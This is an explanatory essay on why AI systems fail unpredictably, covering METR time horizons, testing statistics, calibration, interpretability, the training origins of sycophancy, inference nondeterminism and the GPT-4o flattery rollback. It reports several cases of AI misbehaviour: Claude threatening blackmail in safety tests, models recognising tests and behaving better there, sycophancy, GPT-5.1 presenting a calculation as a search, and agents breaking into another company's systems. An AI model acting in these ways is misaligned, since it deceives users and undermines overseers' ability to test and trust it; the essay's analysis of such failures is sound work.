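Rabanser and colleagues argue against treating inconsistency as a temporary problem that developers can solve just by making models more capable. They accept that a model that always succeeds is consistent by definition, but argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that testers keep writing harder ones.

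The best evidence on the sceptic's side comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model is expected to complete with a given probability. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and has the model try each one six times. It then fits a curve of success against task length. In the newest results, published by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), the horizon at 50 per cent success doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

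An airline has little use for an assistant that succeeds half the time, so horizons at stricter success rates matter more. *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025), reports that METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 per cent success and 25 minutes for 80 per cent. METR says the two horizons have followed very similar trends. If the ratio for GPT-5 still holds, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50 per cent would have a horizon of about five hours at 80 per cent.

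Even an 80 per cent success rate is too low for an assistant that sends refunds unattended. METR does not publish a horizon for 99 per cent success, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extrapolating GPT-5's curve to 99 per cent gives a horizon of about half a minute, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a reason to distrust that figure. METR's curve assumes that tasks get steadily harder for a model with each doubling of their length. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian found that difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes falls inside that range, so a small change in its success rate could change the horizon greatly.

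The estimated growth rate of the time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

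The sceptic is therefore partly right, because a more capable model will usually fail less often at a job of fixed difficulty, such as answering a fare question. At the current pace, the 80 per cent horizon would reach today's 50 per cent horizon in about nine months. But deployers tend to give better models longer tasks and more authority, which brings back the failures.

METR's results also show that a system with an average success rate of 50 per cent can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. By the formula above, its outcome consistency on these tasks would be at least 0.67. Consistent failure on some tasks is easier to manage than unpredictable failure on all of them, provided the deployer can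 tell in advance which group a new task belongs to.

Success on test tasks also seems to overstate success at work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when testers score the whole result instead. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard it sets for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

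OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes similarly uneven performance by the agents its researchers use. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents handled 79 per cent of checks on training runs and completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models. Because results vary this much within one company, a deployer can learn little from a published success rate unless the tasks closely resemble its own.

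Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at 80 per cent success, horizons based on METR's trend are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. He reconstructed the METR horizons from a separate index of model capability, and critics have objected that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. His multiples could be far off, but Epoch AI's result is in the same direction.

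### Steps and trials

An agent usually has to get several steps right in a row. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and failures are independent, a 20-step job succeeds about 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰). For 99 per cent of such jobs to succeed, each step can fail only about once in 2,000 attempts.

Failures often cluster, because one misread date or outdated document can spoil several steps of the same job, leaving more of the other jobs untouched. The share of jobs that succeed could be as high as 99 per cent, if all the failures fell in the same 1 per cent of jobs, or as low as 80 per cent, if no job had more than one failure. The figure of 82 per cent, which assumes that failures are independent, is therefore close to the worst case, as long as each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time in use. An airline that tested each step on short, tidy inputs may find that the success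 rate is lower at the eighteenth step of a long conversation. But an agent sometimes repairs an earlier mistake, which the multiplication does not include.

Bunched errors weaken safeguards that depend on a second opinion. Suppose the assistant gets 2 per cent of cases wrong, and the airline checks its answers against those of a second copy of the same model. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.04 per cent of cases. If both copies went wrong on the same cases, the figure would be 2 per cent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, so multiplying their error rates understates how often both fail. A different model or a clerk would probably be a better check, though either might make the same mistakes.

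Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. Suppose the airline runs 300 tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, 300 tests without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1 per cent. In general, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

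The airline in the cost example handled 100,000 cases a month, with one severe error. To show that severe errors were rarer than that, it would need about 300,000 trials without one, or three months of traffic. It could run fewer trials by testing only the 5,000 cases a month in which the assistant cancels a booking or sends money. If every severe error arises in those cases, one a month is a rate of 1 in 5,000, and about 15,000 trials without a severe error would be enough.

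These trials have to be separate cases that resemble real use. Sixty questions asked five times each do not count as 300 trials, because a model that gets a question right once is likely to get it right again. Ordinary errors need far less testing. If a random sample of 500 conversations contains 10, the true rate is probably between 1 and 3.6 per cent, which is precise enough for most decisions about them.

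### Confidence and guessing

Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including hallucinations and the work of checking for them. A deployer could tolerate a fairly high rate of false statements if the system flagged its doubtful answers.

A system is well calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. Rabanser and colleagues describe an imaginary software team that automatically blocks any change when a reviewing agent is more than 85 per cent confident that the change contains a bug. If only 55 per cent of the warnings the agent gives with 90 per cent confidence are right, the team will block dozens of good changes.

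A clerk can use an assistant's confidence to decide which answers to check only if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, a property the researchers call discrimination. They measure this by pairing each success with each failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence. An assistant that gives every answer 80 per cent confidence and is right 80 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Recent models, Claude models in particular, were much better calibrated than early ones. Their discrimination had generally improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

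If discrimination is good enough, the airline can have the assistant abstain, which means declining to answer and passing the question to a clerk. A wrong answer cost the airline $40 in the earlier example. If a clerk costs $4 a question, the assistant should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 10 per cent.

Many tests discourage models from saying "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average. A developer who uses such a score to choose between models, or as a reward in training, will tend to end up with a model that guesses. If the test deducted three points for each wrong answer, guessing would improve the expected score only when the model was more than 75 per cent confident. Pretraining probably contributes to guessing as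 well, since it teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of the text whether or not the training data contained the relevant fact.

Published hallucination rates also depend on how evaluators count abstentions. Suppose a model faces 1,000 factual questions, answers 700 correctly and 100 wrongly, and declines the other 200. A headline could correctly report that the model was wrong on 10 per cent of all the questions, on 12.5 per cent of those it answered, or on 33 per cent of the 300 it either got wrong or declined.

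The questions matter at least as much, because a test of recalling obscure facts measures something different from a test of summarising a document faithfully. InstructGPT's rate of 21 per cent applies only to supplied documents. Before relying on a published rate, a deployer should find out what the questions were, whether the model could search for answers, and how the grader treated refusals. Otherwise an airline could choose a model that recalls facts well when its assistant mostly needs to read fare rules accurately.

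### Why incident counts are not failure rates

Incident databases cannot show how often AI systems fail. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, which relies on news reports, count failures that became public, but neither records how much people used the systems that failed.

The AI Incident Database's count rose 55 per cent in 2025, but that alone does not show whether incidents per use increased. If use of AI doubled over that year, incidents per use fell by about 22 per cent. If use grew by only a fifth, they rose by about 29 per cent. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident descriptions only to classify causes, not to calculate rates. They want registries to publish how much AI is used alongside incidents, measured for example by the number of systems in use, hours of work or tool calls.

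A deployer can use its own logs to count the occasions on which its system could have failed, but it has to choose carefully what counts as an occasion. Forty wrong refunds a month are 0.04 per cent of the airline's 100,000 conversations, but 0.8 per cent of the 5,000 in which the assistant cancelled a booking or sent money. The second figure is more useful for deciding whether the assistant should still be allowed to cancel bookings and send money.

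Monthly rates can also swing widely. One bad line in a system prompt can produce hundreds of wrong replies in an afternoon, so failures cluster in time as well as within jobs. Pan and colleagues recommend statistical models that account for this clustering. An airline that treats every failure as independent will sometimes mistake a single bad afternoon for a lasting decline in performance.

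## Why the people who trained a model may be unable to say why it failed

If the airline's figures show a lasting rise in wrong refund deadlines, the model's developer may be unable to explain the cause. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses certain words or why it occasionally makes a mistake. He called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

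The description of models as grown more than built comes from Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and leads a team there that studies the inside of models. In *Address by Christopher Olah* (2026), he said that engineers understand an aeroplane because they designed every part and know the physics that acts on it, while models remain mysterious in important ways "even to those of us who train them".

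Researchers at other organisations agree. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) write that the field lacks a fundamental understanding of why models produce their outputs "and what makes them go wrong". They surveyed 34 people who had used methods for explaining models. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either never tested whether their explanation matched the model or assumed that it did. Even so, 26 found the methods at least moderately helpful.

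In 2023, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of understanding what goes on inside AI models, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book that warns against superhuman AI. Researchers at the leading developers objected, and a partner at the firm later conceded that the statement was untrue.

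### Five meanings of "understanding"

People who argue about whether developers understand a failure often have different things in mind. For the wrong refund deadline, understanding could mean any of these:

- predicting the error, or at least how often it will happen
- reproducing it, by getting the same wrong answer from the same input
- locating the change that caused it, such as a reward signal, a batch of training data or a line in the system prompt
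- explaining the mechanism, by tracing the calculation inside the model that made "60" too probable
- repairing it, so that the error stops and no new one takes its place

Developers can often reproduce or fix a failure without being able to explain it. In safety tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude threatened to blackmail a fictional engineer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column reported that June that the company was unsure why. Anthropic could reproduce the behaviour, and it later trained models on new stories in which AI characters in similar situations behave well and explain their reasons. Every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the blackmail test, according to The Next Web (2026). Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic now thinks the blackmail came mainly from internet text that portrays AI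 as evil. That cause is plausible, but the successful fix does not prove it, because good examples might outweigh a bad habit from any source.

OpenAI, by contrast, was able to explain a sillier fault, though nobody had predicted it. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models mentioned goblins far too often. The company traced this to a reward signal, used in training an optional "Nerdy" personality, that favoured creature metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, and that the habit had spread to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* adds that GPT-5.5 had already started training when the company found the cause, and that it had the same fault.

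Researchers can also partly explain how an error happens without knowing what in training produced it. Some models used to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. *If Anyone Builds It* describes how researchers at the lab Transluce looked inside a small model and found strong activity linked to dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed that activity, the model gave the right answer.

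### No rule to read

The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could have explained what every number in it meant and how changing one would affect its play. Nobody can do this for a language model's weights, because training sets them without recording what any of them is for.

Developers can still read every number, including the activations, which are the values that the network's units produce as they process a particular text. But Amodei reports that Anthropic's researchers found most units in language models responded to "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts", which makes the activations hard to interpret.

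The usual explanation is superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is roughly a concept, and a layer's dimensions are the separate numbers it produces. A layer with two units produces two numbers, which mark a point on a plane, and each concept has its own direction on that plane. Two concepts can lie at right angles without interfering with each other, but a third has to overlap with at least one of them.

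*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small trained networks arrange such directions in regular shapes, including triangles. In a triangle, three directions lie 120 degrees apart:

*refund = (1, 0); baggage = (−½, √3/2); bereavement = (−½, −√3/2)*

The layer multiplies each direction by the strength of its concept and adds the results. To read a concept back, an investigator multiplies the layer's two numbers by the two numbers of that concept's direction and adds the products. If only baggage is present, at strength 1, the refund reading is 1 × (−½) + 0 × √3/2, or −0.5. Each reading therefore gives the strength of its own concept minus half the strength of each of the others. Networks commonly set negative values to zero, which removes some of the interference:

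| Concepts present | Readings (refund, baggage, bereavement) | With negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Refund at 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Refund at 1, bereavement at 1 | 0.5, −1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| Refund at 1, bereavement at 0.2 | 0.9, −0.6, −0.3 | 0.9, 0, 0 |
| All three at 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The reading is exact when only one concept is present. When all three are present at equal strength, the layer's two numbers are the same as when none is, so no method can tell the two cases apart. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, work through the same triangle with red, green and blue, and show that a dark red and a salmon pink get identical numbers. The arrangement works as long as no more than two concepts are ever present at once, because every combination then has its own pair of numbers.

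In the third row, the customer faintly mentions a bereavement. The layer's two numbers still carry that information, but the simple reading shows nothing, so an investigator could wrongly conclude that the model had missed the word.

Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so the overlaps are much smaller. For a million concepts in 4,000 dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least about 0.016, according to a bound that Shi and colleagues give. One overlap of that size is tolerable, but if a hundred other concepts were present at full strength, each moving a reading up or down at random by that much, together they would typically shift it by about 0.16.

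The investigator also has to find the directions, whereas in the triangle we chose them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized commercial model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more. Finding a concept's direction does not show that the model used it to produce the wrong answer. Shi and colleagues treat that as a stronger claim, which requires changing the feature and checking the effect on the output.

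### Which part of training caused it

A developer who cannot find the cause in the weights can look for it in the training. But many influences act on the same weights, as they did in the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users. The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspected change and compare the results. With five changes, there are 32 possible combinations to test. Leaving out one change at a time takes only five more runs, but if either of two changes is enough to cause the fault, it will persist when only one is removed, and the test will wrongly suggest that neither is responsible.

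Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is a good test case because several groups have recently tried to trace its origin in models whose developers publish their training data and intermediate versions. The usually suspected cause is preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models on three sets of tasks. After fine-tuning and before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

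Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about one of the same models, OLMo 3 7B. They measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, and found that preference training raised the rate from 12 to 32 per cent.

Both results could be right, because the tests differed. Blank and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and a single objection. The most similar test by Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions with objections that escalated in four steps, and the model already scored 60.5 per cent after fine-tuning, which left less room for a rise. For another model, Tülu 3, both groups found that preference training slightly reduced how often it gave way to objections. The stage of training at which a behaviour seems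 to begin therefore depends partly on how investigators test for it.

Even when it is clear which stage of training caused a failure, the data may contain no bad examples. In about half of OLMo's preference data, a large model had written every answer labelled better and a small model every answer labelled worse. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to a wrong objection. Yet Blank and colleagues found no example of giving in in the data, and removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples had little effect. Swapping the labels on that half, so that the small model's answers counted as better, cut the rate at which the trained model gave in from 35 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

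The researchers then trained 15 models, using different pairs of models to write the answers. The ratio between the two writers' sycophancy explained about three-quarters of the variation in the result. A developer could use this ratio to predict the fault, and could avoid it by choosing other writers, without being able to identify an example that caused it. Deleting every agreeable answer would be a poor alternative. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that where people most strongly preferred the more agreeable answer, agreeing was often appropriate.

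Retraining is expensive, so researchers have developed methods that estimate an example's influence from the adjustments it made to the weights. According to *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), this is difficult because the effect of one example is spread thinly over a vast number of weights. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested such methods on a fault with a known cause. He used reinforcement learning to strengthen a small model's habit of answering one nonsense word with another, by giving extra reward to certain outputs. The estimates were mostly no better at finding the responsible training steps than a ranking by the size of the adjustment, which ignores the habit.

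Retraining did identify the cause. In a closely matched setup, removing the rewarded outputs reduced the habit by 15 to 35 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of random outputs changed nothing. But a single retraining can also mislead. When Nautiyal trained the model three times with the same settings but different random starting numbers, the habit appeared in 100, 40 and 70 per cent of test prompts. If a developer removed some suspect data, retrained once and saw the habit fall from 100 to 40 per cent, the fall could easily be due to chance.

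These were small models, and no company will repeat the pretraining of a leading model to settle a complaint about refund deadlines. Repeating only the later stages of training is more realistic, but it cannot rule out a cause in pretraining.

### The same prompt, a different answer

Investigators usually try to reproduce an error before looking for its cause. Turning off random token sampling should make a model's answers repeatable, but with most commercial services it does not, because of rounding in the model's calculations.

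Computers store the numbers in a model to a limited number of digits. If the limit is three, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order of addition can therefore change the answer, and a model does an enormous number of additions for every token.

The order in which the chips add numbers depends on how many other people are using the service. Serving software handles requests in batches, which grow and shrink with traffic, and the programs on the chips divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the variation to these changes in batch size, rather than to the common explanation that chips work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. The same batch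 always gives the same result, but customers can't control whose requests are batched with theirs. The differences are tiny and usually don't matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks first, and everything generated after that follows from a different text.

In September 2025 the lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with random sampling off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab used programs that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the fixed order raised the time for 1,000 answers from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and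 Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used serving program, builds on this work to offer repeatable answers.

Fixing the order of calculations on one machine does not help if the request later runs on another. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that changing the number or version of chips can change a model's answers. The effect is stronger for models that reason at length, because an early difference has more text in which to grow.

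If the wrong deadline appears as rarely as "New York City" did, ten repeat attempts have only an 8 per cent chance of reproducing it. The airline would need about 370 attempts for a 95 per cent chance. One correct answer on a retry is therefore no reason to doubt the customer's complaint. Tests run at night on a quiet server may never reproduce the error, because the batches are smaller.

### Obstacles outside the network

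Even if researchers could fully understand a model's weights, engineers might not have permission to see the conversation that went wrong. Anthropic's postmortem on its serving faults of summer 2025 reports that its privacy controls limited when engineers could read users' conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. The controls protect customers, but they also keep engineers from seeing the exact input they need to reproduce a fault. The airline could ask customers who complain for permission to use their conversations, though it would then see only the errors that customers noticed.

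Different teams may also change a product at around the same time. Suppose the airline's legal team replaces a policy document on Monday, the web team edits the system prompt on Tuesday, and the developer updates the model on Wednesday. If the system gives more wrong deadlines on Thursday, each team can truthfully say that its change passed its tests. The three changes that made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026 caused a similar problem, because users were complaining about several faults at once. A shared record of every change, with the exact time, is easy to keep and probably helps this kind of investigation more than any study of the model's weights.

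Too much evidence can also make a failure hard to explain. In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. A September 2026 instalment of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that outside investigators had so many records to read that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

A deployer that rents its model has the least evidence about why it failed. Yang and colleagues point out that they could not have done their study with only the final weights, because they also needed the training data and the versions of the model saved during training. The airline does not have even the final weights. It can test the assistant, repeat a question and undo its own changes, but it has to rely on the developer's account of anything inside the model.

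This last obstacle is partly a choice. *Anthropic co-founder hallucinates ghost in the machine*, a reply to Olah's speech, argues that models stay mysterious in part because companies do not disclose where they got their training data. The criticism is fair where outsiders are concerned, but it does not explain why the developers, who have the data, cannot trace a wrong answer to it.

### What developers do know

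Developers know the model's architecture, how they collected and filtered the training data, and the training objective. They can rerun a calculation and record every number in it. Amodei accepts this in a footnote, and adds that people understand many systems, such as economies and snowflakes, in principle but not in detail. In one sense, then, developers can fully explain why the assistant wrote "60": these weights, multiplied by these inputs, gave "60" the highest probability.

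If Anyone Builds It objects that this explanation is at the wrong level. Someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds wants to hear about gears, and an answer about quantum fields is useless to them even if it is true. The objection seems right about the mechanism. The airline wants to know whether the model confused two policies or misread a date, because that would suggest which other questions the model might get wrong.

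Not knowing why a model failed is a weaker objection to claims about repair. AI companies told Axios in 2025 that people need not fully understand a technology to tame or trust it, and medicine offers some support. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain. The airline could likewise use ordinary software to insert the deadline from its policy file, which would stop the error whatever its cause.

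Doctors who didn't know how the drug worked relied on long experience of what it did to patients. A developer that repairs a model without knowing the mechanism behind the failure similarly relies on tests, which cover only the situations somebody thought to include. Claude's score of zero for blackmail is good evidence of how it will behave in scenarios like those in the test, but weaker evidence of how it will behave in unfamiliar ones. For a few uses, even a model that is always right could be unusable if nobody can explain its decisions. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessments, where the law requires a lender to be able to explain its decision.

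## Testing a change before release and noticing when it has gone wrong

Nobody can predict a model's mistakes by reading its weights, so a team has to test any change to a model, prompt or tool. The team first runs fixed evaluations, and experts then try the new version by hand. Next, the team releases it to a small share of users and compares their results with everyone else's. In a staged release, the team gradually increases that share while monitoring the live system and reading user reports. The later checks can catch faults that the earlier ones miss, but by then some customers have already encountered them.

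### Before any customer sees the change

In a fixed evaluation, a team gives the old and new versions the same questions. Writing the questions and checking the expected answers takes staff time, but each run afterwards is quick and costs little, so the team can repeat it for every change.

Such tests are much better at catching a known fault that returns than a new one. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, looked back at 15 failures in a personal-assistant agent with more than 800 automatic checks on its operation. The checks in place beforehand could not have fully prevented any of them, but the ones Wu added afterwards would stop 13 from happening again. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem.

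Test questions also tend to be harder and stranger than real ones. One set that OpenAI uses consists of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked whether scores on this set predicted a new model's behaviour in ordinary use. The scores predicted whether a kind of forbidden content would become more or less frequent after a release 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance, among kinds whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Models can often recognise a test. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work to sort, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of those from conventional evaluations as tests, against 5.4 per cent of those from real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

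OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that replaying real conversations gave better predictions. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. On the same kinds of content, this predicted the direction of change 92 per cent of the time. Predicting the actual rates was harder. The median error was a factor of 1.5, but one estimate for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in that model, replay did no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. Replay also cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, so rarer faults still need tests designed to provoke them.

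An airline could replay its own logs in this way, but not with live tools, because a replayed refund request might send the money again. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, in which a model plays the customer and software answers the agent's tool calls with invented results. A hundred such conversations take less than ten minutes. The first version of the bank's card-management agent unnecessarily transferred the customer to a human in 22.4 per cent of simulated conversations. Three revisions raised the figure to between 28.8 and 34 per cent, and the team could discard them without trying them on real customers. A fourth lowered it to 16 per cent.

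The simulated customers were not very lifelike. Real customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89 per cent of conversations, and simulated ones in only 22 per cent. Across four versions of an earlier agent, the simulator picked out the same best and worst versions as real conversations did but swapped the middle two. It also stops at the tool call, so it cannot reveal a fault in the bank's own systems. (Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator.)

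A team should also test the whole product, because a model can behave differently inside it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that having models reconsider and refine their answers in a loop, as agents do, made them more sycophantic than they were in a single exchange.

Experts who simply use the new version can notice a fault that nobody has written a test for. But their time is expensive, and they see few conversations. If a fault affects 0.8 per cent of conversations, an expert who tries 50 has only a one-in-three chance of seeing it. An expert's unease is also hard to weigh against good test scores, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

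### The GPT-4o update

That month OpenAI was preparing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs what happened from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety evaluations. They then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. A version known internally as HH won. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

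The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH by hand and said it felt off, because it did too much to prolong the conversation and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the reporters that the team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI describes a weaker warning. It says that some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off" and some worried more about its changed tone and style, but that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

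No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and had research under way on related problems. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Without such a test, OpenAI had only a few people's judgement to weigh against good scores and a favourable A/B test, and it chose to rely on the scores and the A/B test.

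The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. They complained at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the fault.

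In that statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a fuller account, published on 2 May, it blamed the combination of training changes described earlier, which included the reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked and then tested whether users liked it, so a larger A/B test would only have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

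Withdrawing HH did not fully remove the fault, because the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly described "the last couple of" updates as annoying. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further because it would have lost the late-March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

### Whether later releases kept to the new rules

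OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It said it would run an extra trial with volunteers for some releases and list known limitations in its announcements.

OpenAI did start testing for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives the main GPT-5 model a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so a good result on a similar score is weaker evidence than it looks. Early A/B tests with live users are more reassuring, as sycophantic replies were 69 per cent rarer for free users and 75 per cent rarer for paying users. That October, OpenAI announced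 new evaluation sets for sensitive conversations, after working with more than 170 mental health experts.

It is less clear whether a bad result would stop a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that both new models scored slightly worse than their immediate predecessors on emotional reliance, which covers replies that encourage an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI released them anyway and said it was investigating. The decision is defensible, because the tests were deliberately difficult and the Instant model still did better than the version from August. But many harmful changes would also look slightly worse on one measure and better on others before release.

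GPT-5.1 also introduced a fault that OpenAI was not yet tracking. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a search. Williams and colleagues found that replaying earlier conversations would have revealed this before release.

Commercial pressure also continued. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that many users disliked GPT-5's cooler manner and that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new model was not connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI points out that people may return to a product because it is useful, but daily return was also one of the measures on which HH had won.

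OpenAI introduced the strictest rule so far with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company says that an alignment evaluation can now block a model even before its own staff use it. It adopted the rule alongside other protections for a model with dangerous hacking skills, and the rule is not evidence that flattery would stop a launch. System cards cannot show whether flattery would do so, since they describe models that the company released.

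### How large a comparison has to be

An A/B test can miss even a fault that users dislike, if too few of them encounter it or complain. Suppose customers complain about 1 per cent of normal requests and 10 per cent of faulty ones. If a new version introduces a fault that affects 0.8 per cent of requests, the team has to detect a rise in the complaint rate from 1 per cent to 1.072 per cent (0.992 × 1 + 0.008 × 10).

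The usual formula for the number of requests needed on each side is:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

*p₁* and *p₂* are the two complaint rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size. The last column of the table assumes that an airline with 100,000 requests a month sends half to each version.

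| Requests with the fault | Complaint rate | Requests needed on each side | Time the airline needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 1.07% | about 310,000 | 6 months |
| 4% | 1.36% | about 14,000 | 9 days |
| 16% | 2.44% | about 1,300 | less than a day |

The difference in complaint rates is squared in the formula, so a fault that is 20 times as common takes about 240 times fewer requests to detect. A comparison would quickly reveal a fault affecting 16 per cent of requests, as Anthropic's misrouting bug did at its peak in 2025. The figures are somewhat optimistic because they treat requests as independent, while one annoyed customer may complain several times.

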